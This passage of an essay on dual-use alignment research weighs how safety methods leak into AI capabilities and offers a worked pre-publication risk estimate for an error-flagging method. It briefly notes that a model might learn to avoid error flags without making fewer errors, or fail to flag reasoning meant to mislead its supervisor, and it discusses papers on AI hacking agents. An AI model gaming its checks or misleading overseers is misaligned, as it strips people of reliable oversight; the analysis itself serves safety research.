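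*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written research proposals in four fields with papers published in those fields in 2026. The six models that wrote the proposals had read literature that ended in 2025. They picked up the fields' tasks and methods but rarely predicted the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Experts rated the ideas without knowing which came from models, and the models' proposals fell furthest short of the real papers on expected success.

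Writing proposals differs from forecasting, and people might do better than these models. But the pattern resembles what happened with induction heads, where a reader could have foreseen the test that designers would use but not the H3 or Mamba architectures.

### Recognizing a risk and acting on it

Foresight matters less if authors who see a risk do nothing about it. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers about AI agents that break into computer systems. The possible misuse is unusually obvious because anyone who obtains such an agent can point it at a new target.

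Even so, only 31 of the papers, or 57%, acknowledged that the work was dual-use, and 19 of those gave a concrete example or impact. Eight papers, or 15%, reported a specific countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to stop AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers kept the agent from doing damage during the experiments. Half the papers came with public code or included attack prompts.

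Only nine of the 54 papers mentioned that better language models would make the agents more effective, and only two noted that this would also make them more dangerous to others. This is easy to forecast, because many such agents can run on a newer model with few changes.

These figures are about misuse rather than leaks, and some authors may have taken precautions they did not report. But if fewer than six in ten papers mention such an obvious danger, alignment papers probably won't mention a leak that depends on another team changing the method's objective.

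Conferences have begun to demand more. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six computer security conferences, all of which may reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires authors to weigh benefits and harms and to describe either their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated. Most of the 54 papers came out before these rules, so a later audit could show whether the rules changed anything.

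Machine learning began its own version of this experiment in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference introduced broader-impact statements. Happe and Cito mention audits of these statements as closely related to their own work. An audit can show which risks authors named, but to learn whether they were right, somebody would have to return to the same papers years later and find out who used the results.

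### The routes compared

How much a reader can see at publication depends on the route. The cases from each route suggest the following pattern:

| Route | Visible at publication | Clear only after adoption | Lag in known cases | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a training technique | Whether users can replace the objective, and any gain on ordinary tasks | Whether the method works on other tasks and survives heavy training | 2 years from Constitutional AI to DeepSeek-V3; 5 years from RLHF in games to InstructGPT | Taking the first results as a guide to later importance |
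| Easier use and release | Which obstacle to release the result removes | Demand, and how competitors and governments react | About 9 months from InstructGPT to ChatGPT | Getting the direction right but the size wrong |
| General insight | Which simple skill designers might test for | Which designs work, and whether they last in larger models | 9 months from induction heads to H3; over 4 years to Kimi K3, if the finding influenced it | Dismissing the insight when the first designs fade |
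| Datasets and benchmarks | Difficulty, size, licence and ease of marking | Whether scores still mean anything once models have trained on similar material | 4 months from GPQA to Claude 3 | Expecting the test to last longer than it does |
| Shared tools | Whether the code accepts any objective, and what hardware it needs | How many people use it, and for what | About 2 years from Inspect to PostTrainBench | Guessing the number of users from the quality of the design |

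The lag in the table is the time from publication to a clear use by someone outside the original work, or to a much wider use by the same company. The largest effect can come later. GPQA, for example, appeared in Anthropic's announcement within four months, but scores took longer to rise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

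The differences in lag seem to reflect how much work adopters have to do. A developer can run a new benchmark in an afternoon and publish the score with the next model. Reusing a training technique requires new data, code and experiments. A new kind of layer has to work in small models before anyone will risk an expensive training run on it. If this is right, it is much easier to predict when a benchmark will first be used than when the first large model will be built on an insight. But each row is based on only a few cases, found by people who were looking for leaks, so the lags are better read as examples than as averages.

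### Kind, size and timing

The most predictable part of a leak is the kind of use people will find for the method. The paper contains much of the information needed to predict this, such as what the method optimizes, whether a user can replace that objective, and what data and hardware it needs. For RLHF and TRL, this information was enough to identify likely uses.

Sometimes even the kind of use is unexpected. It was not obvious that adversarial training would improve language models, and TRL's developers never planned for it to become a library.

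Size is much harder, because it depends on several things that aren't in the paper. Suppose a forecaster multiplies three estimates: how many developers will adopt a method, how much each will gain, and how long the method will stay useful before something replaces it. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of

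3^√3 ≈ 6.7

If all three estimates are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the forecast will be off by a factor of 27. Improving one estimate helps only a little. Even if the forecaster knew exactly how much each developer would gain, the typical error would still be a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7.

Real disagreements can be even larger, as Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT show. A good measurement in the paper doesn't solve the problem either, since the gain on MATH poorly predicted how widely developers would use process supervision for training.

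When a leak appears depends on when other obstacles are removed. Designers could not make full use of the induction test until somebody found a fast way to train layers like Mamba's. Using a network's internal activity as a reward required good probes, a capable model to label the data, and a reason to spend money on the problem.

Even specialists can be badly wrong about timing over a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This forecast was about model abilities rather than leaks, but predicting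 when a leak will matter often requires predicting those abilities. For instance, a method that needs a reliable model as a judge becomes useful only when such a model exists.

Of the well-known cases, GPQA comes closest to meeting the strict standard for foreseeability, which requires that a reader could have predicted who would use the work, what they would use it for, and roughly how much it would help. A reader in 2023 could have named the developers who would report scores on GPQA, and could reasonably have guessed that it would help them compare models without adding much to progress. RLHF, induction heads and TRL all fail the standard because a reader could not have predicted the size of the gain. Nearly all the well-known leaks would meet a looser standard that required predicting only the use, but so would a very large number of papers that nobody ever used for capabilities.

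### Hindsight and missing cases

The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has counted the alignment papers that never leaked. The famous cases became famous because somebody adopted the result. Without a count of the others, it is impossible to say how reliably a warning sign predicts a leak.

How well a replaceable objective predicts a leak depends on how many papers that didn't leak also had one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 alignment papers leaked, and 18 of those 20 had a replaceable objective. If 400 of the other 980 papers also had one, then only 18 out of 418 papers with a replaceable objective leaked, or about 4%. If only 40 of the others had one, the figure would be 18 out of 58, or 31%. A reviewer might ignore a 4% risk but delay publication over a 31% risk, and we can't tell from the famous cases which figure is closer to the truth.

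Hindsight also distorts judgements about which leaks could have been foreseen. Once we know that DeepSeek used model feedback to train DeepSeek-V3, Bai and colleagues' remark about altering the objective stands out. A reader in 2022 would have seen it among dozens of suggestions for future work, most of which led nowhere. Memory is unreliable too, as Habryka admitted when recalling his early disagreement with Christiano about RLHF.

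The sheets avoid some of this because researchers wrote them before the outcome was known, but they have their own selection problem. Researchers who volunteer to fill in a questionnaire about existential risk have probably thought about side effects more than most. They also want to publish their papers, which gives them a reason to find the risks acceptable.

Withholding also removes cases from the public record. If researchers keep back the results they expect to leak most, as Fluri and colleagues did with some of their ideas, their most important predictions are never tested publicly. The leaks on record are mainly those that researchers did not foresee, considered minor, or thought were outweighed by the benefits of publishing. People may therefore be better at foreseeing leaks than the record suggests, but only the researchers who withheld something could know.

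## Does a leak matter if others would have found the result anyway?

A leak still matters if others would have found the result later, but only for the time in between (the counterfactual lead). If an alignment team publishes a training method in January and a company would have published it in June, the field gets the method five months earlier. If others would have found the result anyway, the estimate of the leak's effect should therefore be smaller, but the lead is zero only if someone else would have published the result just as soon.

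Christiano applied this to money when he and Habryka argued about ChatGPT. He wanted to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far, rather than credit it with billions of dollars. If GPT-4 would otherwise have drawn the public's attention to language models, as he thought likely, ChatGPT brought that attention forward by three and a half months.

### Do leads grow over time?

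*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), a LessWrong post from the AI company Conjecture, warns that small early gains compound. In the comments, one of its authors gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. After ten years, the extra investment would be $12.4 billion.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding doesn't change the lead. Suppose investment would otherwise have started at $200 billion, so the discovery raises it by 1%. At 20% a year, investment takes about 20 days to grow by 1%. Ten years later the total is about $1,240 billion, and the field needs the same 20 days to make up the $12.4 billion difference. In general, if capabilities grow at rate k and a result multiplies them by m,

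lead = ln(m) / k

and the date doesn't appear in the formula. The post's own graph seemed to show a small gain with a huge effect, but Shah pointed out that the "small" gain was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

Another commenter wondered whether the answer would differ if growth were faster than exponential. It wouldn't, provided that the speed of progress depends only on how advanced the field is. The result then moves the field further along a curve it would have followed anyway.

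In practice, a lead can shrink because building chip factories and training new researchers still takes time. One commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. A lead can also grow if an impressive result brings in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Habryka had this worry about ChatGPT, and a growth formula can't rule it out.

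### Christiano's small-share argument

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that we should normally expect safety research to cause only a small part of progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Research also has diminishing returns when many people work at once, so adding a few more makes little difference. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

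A commenter on the Conjecture post put numbers on a similar argument:

- **A**, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, is 1–10%.
- **B**, how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capabilities, compared with someone working on them directly, is 10%.
- **C**, how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month, is 10.

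Multiplying the three inputs, all of which are guesses, gives a harm equal to 1–10% of the benefit of the safety work. A and B alone imply that safety research adds the equivalent of 0.1–1% to the capabilities workforce. In the formula Tadepalli uses, this would make software progress 0.06–0.55% faster, or five hours to two days of extra progress a year.

The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about B. Many people in AI safety seemed to put it at 100%, and at 1,000% for good alignment work. At 1,000%, the harm would be between one and ten times the benefit. The commenter also warned that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics out of caution would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less safety work overall, because researchers would crowd into the topics that remained.

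The small-share argument is good evidence about the average project, and a reason not to treat all alignment research as suspect. It is much weaker evidence about a project with a replaceable objective and a clear gain on ordinary tasks, because B could be 1% for most papers and far above 100% for a few.

### How many people are looking for the same thing?

Steiner replied to this kind of argument in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*. He estimated that roughly 300,000 people work on AI and roughly 300 on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But few of the 300,000 work on any one problem. He counted about 50 papers on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unusual inputs, at a large machine learning conference in 2022, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that total.

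Many of those papers offered tricks for protecting existing products. An alignment researcher who expects much more powerful AI will look for robustness that would still work in such systems, which is also more useful for building them. Steiner therefore put the effective crowd at about ten. He called this a "guesstimate", and only the count of papers is based on data.

A simple model shows why the size of the crowd matters. Suppose n other teams are looking for a result, each would need T years on average to find it alone, and their chances are independent and constant over time. The average wait until one of them succeeds is

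expected lead = T / n

If T is ten years, a crowd of 1,000 gives a lead of less than four days, and a crowd of ten gives a lead of a year. This lead is on one sub-problem, not AI as a whole. If robustness accounted for 1% of progress in AI, a year's lead on it would advance AI as a whole by about four days.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how many others were likely to develop RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help sell language models. He added that no other capabilities lab had set up RLHF before ChatGPT except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. The lack of other labs is fairly good evidence that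 few people were pursuing RLHF in those years. But it doesn't show how long others would have waited once chatbots became valuable, and Christiano claimed that somebody would have done it when it mattered commercially.

### What if everyone reasons this way?

The Conjecture post makes two better objections. One is that a result that seems obvious to its discoverers may not be obvious to anyone else. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to work through a problem step by step. According to the post, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread. A commenter disputed this history, saying that labs had often discussed the idea and that it became popular when models got good enough to benefit. If the commenter is right, publishing the trick earlier would have gained very little time, because a result can't speed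 up progress until it is useful.

The other objection is that many small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. Suppose ten teams are about to find the same method, a week apart. Each can truthfully say, when its turn comes, that publishing gives the field a lead of only one week. But if all ten held back, the field might wait a year. The counterfactual lead is the right measure for one team deciding alone, but it understates what a shared rule could achieve. Adding up separate estimates can also overstate the total. If a discovery needed two people, each can claim the whole lead, so the sum counts it twice.

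### Three claims that are hard to combine

By 2026, some safety researchers wanted to speed up particular capabilities on purpose, because alignment research needs them. One candidate was reasoning about questions with no answer key, as in philosophy. Their supporters sometimes make three claims that don't fit together easily:

1. The research is very tractable, and AI companies are neglecting it.
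2. The skills it improves overlap with general capabilities.
3. It won't speed up capabilities much, because companies have spent so many billions that they have already found the easy gains.

If the first two claims are true, then at least one fairly easy gain in capabilities is still available, which contradicts the third. Supporters can give up the first claim, but then the project is harmless mainly because it will probably fail. They can instead give up the second, but then they need to show that a model can get better at philosophy without getting better at other reasoning that nobody can check.

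The claims could both be true if the overlap is real but small, or if the research is easy only for people with unusual expertise. Still, the argument is a useful check on "others would have found it anyway", because it applies to ordinary alignment research too. If a team says nobody else would do its work, it can't also say that others would have found the results just as soon.

### Discoveries hours apart

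AI systems may be making leads much shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models found nearly identical proofs on the same day, 16 October. OpenAI published its proof ten days later, after three outside scientists had made it more readable, and Anthropic followed within hours.

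In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture that certain algebraic expressions are easy to define but can't be computed efficiently. Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* reports that OpenAI posted its proof six hours after Anthropic. If either company had withheld its proof, the public would have waited at most six hours longer.

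But when two groups announce a result close together, the second might have taken much longer without the first. OpenAI started its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, after its researchers heard rumours that two famous problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It announced a solution a week later. Without the rumours, it might have started much later. People who hear that a problem has been solved learn that it is worth trying, so the first discovery can make the second happen sooner.

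A common cause can also lead teams to the same result without their hearing about each other's work. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two teams that used AI to solve the same cryptography problem without knowing about each other. Both had heard about the problem at the same talk that month. One team's paper credits an AI model with the construction and the main ideas of the proof. In the T / n formula, an AI system that many people can use reduces T for everyone at once.

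The coincidence is also why these cases made the news. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly 10% of them, using about three hours of heavy computing on each. A person or a better model that solves one of the other 90% could still have a long lead over others.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

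Everyone in complexity theory knew the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a proof checker can verify whether an argument establishes it, so two companies with similar models could work on the same problem and recognize success. Alignment methods rarely begin with a problem that is already well known and has a checkable solution. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the hard part of alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which directions matter. AI is rapidly taking over the technical work that comes afterwards. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the related point that tests of AI research in general favour tasks that a program can mark, while work inside companies is messier.

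Christiano expects the difference to matter less. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts that AI will start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already started to automate mathematics. Each view could be right about a different kind of result. Once somebody has defined a score, agents can search for methods that raise it, as Anthropic's automated researchers did for alignment failures, so leads on such methods should shrink. If the main contribution is noticing that something is worth measuring, faster search helps less, and the lead could still be months or years.

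### Shorter leads, faster progress

A leak that gives a shorter lead can be just as large if AI development has sped up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

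If the whole field doubled its speed, a result that others would have found in eight weeks would take them four. But the field would make as much progress in those four weeks as it used to make in eight, so the shorter lead would be just as large in capabilities.

Calendar time matters to people whose work doesn't speed up, such as legislators. Christiano wrote in 2023 that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening each week in 2018. By November 2026, he thought AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft (*Paul Christiano*, interview by Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). If the next year is as dangerous as he now believes, speeding up AI progress by a week could do much more harm than it did when he worked on RLHF.

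### Where the lead matters most

Estimates for general insights depend most on the counterfactual lead, because it could range from nothing to several years. If Olsson and colleagues had never published on induction heads, designers could still have tested for associative recall, which researchers had studied since 1969. That suggests the lead for the test itself was short. But nobody knows when designers would have become convinced that such a simple skill mattered so much in language models.

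Training techniques are nearly as sensitive, and how long their lead lasts depends on timing. A method may have few competitors for years if it is published before it has commercial value, as RLHF was in 2017, but it will have many if every company already has the same problem. DeepSeek used model feedback in 2024, when capable models were widely available as judges, so it might soon have tried something similar without Constitutional AI.

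Shared tools and benchmarks usually give their users only a short lead, because substitutes are available. A team without TRL could have used another library, and a developer without GPQA could have paid experts to write hard questions. The leak's effect is then limited to the advantage over the next best option, for as long as that advantage lasts. Expensive data such as PRM800K's step labels are a partial exception, because a small team might never have been able to pay for its own.

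Research that makes a model easier to release is different because another company's discovery may not help. If Anthropic builds a classifier that lets it sell a powerful model safely, OpenAI's equivalent doesn't help Anthropic's customers unless OpenAI shares it. The lead depends on how long Anthropic would have needed to find another safeguard, and each month of delay would lose it sales. An outsider could estimate those lost sales from the company's revenue more easily than anyone could estimate when a rival would have discovered induction heads.

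## How would one assess a new result before publishing it?

Before a team publishes an alignment result, it knows more about the result than any reader will, and it can still change its mind. It could assess the risk of a leak in seven steps:

1. Describe the result without its safety motive.
2. Ask one or two questions about each of the five routes.
3. Measure safety and general capabilities before and after applying the method.
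4. Name the people who are likely to adopt the result for capabilities.
5. Estimate how far the result would bring AI progress forward.
6. Weigh that cost against the safety benefit and decide how widely to publish.
7. Write down which signs of a leak to look for after release.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend step 3. Steps 1 and 4 adapt two questions that Steiner suggests in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*. The choices in step 6 come mostly from Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. The rest, including the formula for step 5, is a synthesis based on the known leaks. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

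Suppose a team has found a way to train language models to flag errors in their own reasoning. The team wants people who supervise AI systems to be able to check the flagged steps first instead of reading everything.

### Describing the result

A team might write in its paper that its method helps human supervisors find mistakes. A description that leaves out this motive would say that after a day of training on 20,000 labelled solutions, a model can predict which steps of its own reasoning are wrong. A capabilities developer who read the second description would immediately think of having the model retry those steps. The first description makes that use harder to see because it assumes a person will read the predictions.

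The second description also makes the questions about each route easier to answer:

| Route | Questions | Answers for error flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a training technique | What would a developer have to change to train for something else? Does the method help with ordinary tasks? | Very little. A model that can find its errors may be able to correct them |
| Easier use and release | Which complaint from customers, or which condition for release, does it deal with? | Customers complain about confident mistakes |
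| General insight | Does the result explain why networks succeed or fail at something useful? | Perhaps, if the team learns how a model recognizes an error |
| Datasets and benchmarks | Could developers train on the data or compete for the best score? | Both, since the labelled errors have clear right answers |
| Shared tools | Would the code run with another objective, and how much time would it save? | Yes, but existing libraries save almost as much |

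A team can answer these questions in an afternoon, and it can do so before publishing as well as before starting a project, when it can still choose a different one.

### Measuring both sides

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves the safety metric and whether somebody could use it to increase general capabilities. In 2022, they suggested checking for capability gains with tests such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. A team working on language models today would use tests of mathematics, science and coding.

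The second measurement covers both the side effects of training and the effect of using the flags. The method may have a capability externality even if the model's mathematics score is the same before and after training, because a developer would use the flags. The team should therefore also let the model rewrite every step it flags and then mark the answers again. It also needs a control in which the model rewrites the same number of steps chosen at random, because a second attempt can help even if the flags are useless.

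Small tests can easily miss a gain. If two equally good models each answer 300 different questions and get about 70% right, their scores will differ by chance by up to about 7 percentage points in 95% of cases. With 4,000 questions each, that range shrinks to about 2 points. The team needs fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones and compares the results question by question.

This test could lead the team to the discovery it was worried about, a good way to use its method for capabilities. The team can limit the problem by testing a small model, stopping once it has a rough figure, and leaving the set-up out of the paper.

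The safety benefit is harder to measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something dangerous, even when people try to provoke it. On this view, the 0.1% of failures are more informative than the 99.9% score. If a model flags 90% of its errors, the team should look closely at the other 10%, because the model might reliably flag slips in arithmetic but fail to flag reasoning meant to mislead its supervisor.

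The team will therefore usually know the effect on capabilities more precisely than the effect on safety. This could bias its decision in either direction. A cautious team may give too much weight to the effect on capabilities because it has a number for it, while an enthusiastic team may treat a good average score as proof of safety.

### Naming the adopters

The team should now name the kinds of user and say what each would do with the result. For error flagging, the most likely adopters are companies that train reasoning models. They could use the flags to choose among solutions or to decide when a model should try again. Companies that sell coding agents might use them to stop an agent before it builds on a faulty step. A university group might want the labelled data because it can't afford to label its own.

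The team should also write down why each potential user might not adopt the result. A company may already have a better checker, or it may find that the model learns to avoid flags without making fewer errors. DeepSeek's experience with process rewards is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

If the team can't think of any adopters, that is better evidence that nobody will reuse the technique than that nobody will use the general insight behind it. Network designers who read about induction heads, for example, had to invent their own use for the finding. Hobbhahn and Chan advise less experienced researchers to ask someone more senior when they are unsure, and an experienced colleague is most helpful for foreseeing this kind of indirect use.

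### Estimating the cost in weeks

A simple formula turns these answers into an estimate:

weeks of progress brought forward = sum over the five routes of p × g × d

Here p is the chance that people adopt the result for capabilities by that route, and g is the fractional rise in the rate of AI progress if they do. The counterfactual lead, d, is the number of weeks until others would have found the result anyway. For instance, if a result makes the whole field 1% faster for 50 weeks, the field ends up half a week ahead. If the chance of that is only 20%, the expected acceleration is 0.1 weeks.

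With assumed inputs, the error-flagging method gives:

| Route | p | g | d (weeks) | p × g × d (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a training technique | 40% | 0.5% | 26 | 0.052 |
| General insight | 2% | 5% | 52 | 0.052 |
| Easier use and release | 30% | 0.2% | 26 | 0.016 |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 30% | 0.1% | 26 | 0.008 |
| Shared tools | 50% | 0.05% | 13 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | | 0.13 |

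The total is about 0.9 days.

Values of g apply to the whole field, so they should be small. If a method speeds up a tenth of all capabilities work by 5%, g is about 0.5%. In the formula Tadepalli uses, that is equivalent to about 0.9% more research labour everywhere. A g of 5% is equivalent to about 9% more, which very few single papers could achieve.

The formula assumes that the effects are small, that they can be added together, and that the team counts each one only once. Suppose a company uses error flags to train a better model and then earns more from it. The improvement in the model belongs under reuse of a training technique, and the research funded by the extra revenue belongs under easier use and release. Putting the whole gain under both would count much of it twice.

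### Rare leaks and likely ones

General insight is one-twentieth as likely as reuse of the technique, but it contributes as much to the total because its effect would be larger. It would bring progress forward by 18 days, compared with less than a day for reuse.

The average of 0.9 days therefore doesn't describe any likely outcome very well. There is a 98% chance that the insight route contributes nothing, in which case the other four routes together add at most a day and a half. In the remaining 2% of cases, the total is at least 18 days.

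Hobbhahn and Chan expect research findings in general to follow this pattern, with a few having disproportionately large effects. They warn that a team that has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too. In the example, a team that published 30 papers like this one would still have a 55% chance of never seeing a leak through the insight route.

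### Which inputs matter?

Suppose the team has decided in advance to publish in full only if the expected cost is below two days. It can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the decision changes:

| Change to the inputs | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 days |
| Developers are certain to adopt the tool | 0.9 days |
| Every lead is half as long | 0.5 days |
| The technique's lead is 52 weeks, not 26 | 1.3 days |
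| The chance of a general insight is 10%, not 2% | 2.4 days |
| The technique speeds up progress by 3%, not 0.5% | 2.7 days |
| All three inputs for general insight are three times as large | 10.4 days |

The team should put much more effort into estimating the chance of a general insight than into refining its guess about the tool, because the total passes the two-day limit once the chance of a general insight reaches about 8%. People can't reliably tell a 2% chance from an 8% chance, so the team shouldn't treat its result as safely below the limit. It could show the work to a trusted network designer and ask whether the finding suggests anything, or check how often similar findings have led to new designs.

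The leads are uncertain for the reasons Christiano, Steiner and others have debated. But halving every lead only halves the total, while an error in g for the most important route can multiply the total several times.

### Is the safety benefit worth it?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why a faster schedule has a downside. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers can use the systems at each level of capability for only half as long before better ones replace them, so they make less progress on safety before the next level arrives. A leak of 0.9 days has the same effect on a tiny scale, because researchers have about a day less to prepare for every later system.

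The LessWrong post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that most practical alignment techniques somewhat shorten the time until very powerful AI and also improve the chance that it goes well, so researchers should compare the two effects instead of sorting research into safe and dangerous. Its example is RLHF, which it treats as both an alignment and a capabilities technique. It criticizes RLHF for helping a great deal with the alignment that companies need to sell a product, but little with stopping a superintelligent system from killing everyone.

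Weighing the two effects is a better way to think about publication than a yes-or-no label, but they have no common unit. The downside of error flagging is measured in weeks. Its benefit might be that supervisors catch a larger share of errors, and nobody knows how much that lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

One option is to express both the safety benefit and the capabilities leak in weeks, measuring the benefit by how long ordinary safety research would take to make an equally useful advance. One guess, from the debate about counterfactual leads, is that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. If the team accepts that guess, its method must advance safety research by at least 1.3 weeks to outweigh the leak. If it weights the two equally, 0.13 weeks is enough. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore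 still disagree about publishing because they weigh harm and benefit differently.

A commenter on the post links to a proposal to consider how much research remains. Suppose alignment needs another 500 weeks of work at today's pace and dangerous AI needs another 250, a ratio of two. A result that advances each by one week leaves 499 and 249, a slightly worse ratio. A result that advances alignment by two weeks and capabilities by one leaves 498 and 249, which keeps the ratio at two. On this view, the less time there is relative to the remaining alignment work, the more a project must advance alignment for each week it advances capabilities. The proposal is hard to apply because nobody knows how much work remains on either.

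*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) includes a similar trade-off in a mathematical model of companies competing to build AGI. In the model, a share ρ of the money for alignment research speeds up capabilities instead. The gain in safety is proportional to 1 − ρ and the gain in capabilities to ρ. Ignoring how productive each kind of work is, the ratio of safety gains to capabilities gains falls from 4 when ρ is 20% to 1 when it is 50%. Once ρ passes a critical value, more funding makes the race more dangerous. Kapelko concludes that a new funder's first difficulty is finding projects that don't accelerate the race, rather than finding enough money.

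The conclusion follows if the leaking share, ρ, is large enough, but the model doesn't determine how large it is. Kapelko proposes measuring ρ with the correlation between safety scores and capabilities that Ren and colleagues studied. That correlation describes how scores vary across AI models, so it is a poor guide to what share of a grant will help capabilities developers.

A ratio also omits the size of the gains and losses. A method that loses one hour and gains ten hours has the same ratio as one that loses ten weeks and gains 100 weeks. Ratios are useful for ranking projects when researchers can't do all of them. For a single publication, a better test is whether the gain exceeds the loss at a stated exchange rate.

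### Harms that the estimate leaves out

A leak isn't the only way an alignment result can do harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a guide for governments and foundations, describe three others:

- People may gain a false sense of security and stop taking precautions.
- The result may push a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit.
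- A better-aligned system may serve a malicious owner more effectively.

Error flagging could cause the first of these harms. Supervisors who get used to useful flags may stop reading unflagged steps, including those with errors the model did not detect. The team can test this by giving people flagged solutions that also contain unflagged errors and counting how many of the unflagged errors they find. The result belongs on the safety side of the comparison and could change the decision more than speeding up progress by a fraction of a day.

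### How widely to publish

The team can publish in full, narrow the work, share it with only a few people, or decide not to do it at all. The last option is easiest before the project starts.

Narrowing would gain little for error flagging. Leaving out the data and code might remove two of the smaller routes and save about two hours. Leaving out the explanation of how a model recognizes its errors might remove the insight route and save almost nine hours, or 40% of the total. But other safety researchers need the code to repeat the experiment and the explanation to judge when the method will fail. Readers might also work out the explanation themselves, so nine hours is the most the team could save by leaving it out.

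The levels of publication that Hobbhahn and Chan distinguish also offer researchers different benefits. A private document usually doesn't reach newcomers to the field. Academics rarely count a forum post as research, so a preprint is the lowest level that earns recognition from them. A major conference brings the most prestige.

The levels overlap because promotion can carry a forum post to a wider audience. One of Nanda's posts spread widely among academics after his Twitter summary of it went viral. A team that chooses a forum to keep its audience small should therefore also avoid promoting the post.

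Hobbhahn and Chan suggest sharing work with high capabilities potential only with a few trusted people at first, and publishing work with low potential widely. They point out that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. They think finding more evidence for something already known, such as by identifying one more circuit in a network, carries very little risk. They also tell newcomers not to worry much about a first project, because it is very unlikely to cause serious harm.

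A team can run the estimate for each level. If sharing error flagging privately cut each probability of adoption by 90%, the estimate would fall from 22 hours to about two. The team would then have to decide whether a 20-hour reduction justifies losing most of the method's users in safety research. With these inputs, publishing in full seems better, as long as a knowledgeable colleague sees no obvious use for the insight.

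### Should researchers do work that they can't publish?

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers, including Nanda, for their opinions. Nanda cared most about which research people do and what the field admires. He wanted a large field that values understanding over better scores, and thought that most research too harmful to publish probably wasn't worth doing. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He recommended asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of networks, but found tracing indirect effects too hard and too paralysing.

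This advice is sensible for most projects, but it excludes much of what happened with induction heads. Olsson and colleagues improved people's understanding of networks, and the leak came when designers built on that understanding. Nanda did worry about direct effects of that kind, so the difficulty is deciding which effects count as direct. In the error-flagging example, ignoring indirect effects would leave out the insight route, the only one that could produce a leak lasting weeks.

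Casper also thought that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that people who do such work should have no financial stake in it. He wanted the discussion to cover more than interpretability, since RLHF was already having a much larger effect. He added that it may be especially important to publish techniques that make networks easier to understand but less capable. Developers have little commercial reason to adopt them, so publishing them is less likely to advance capabilities.

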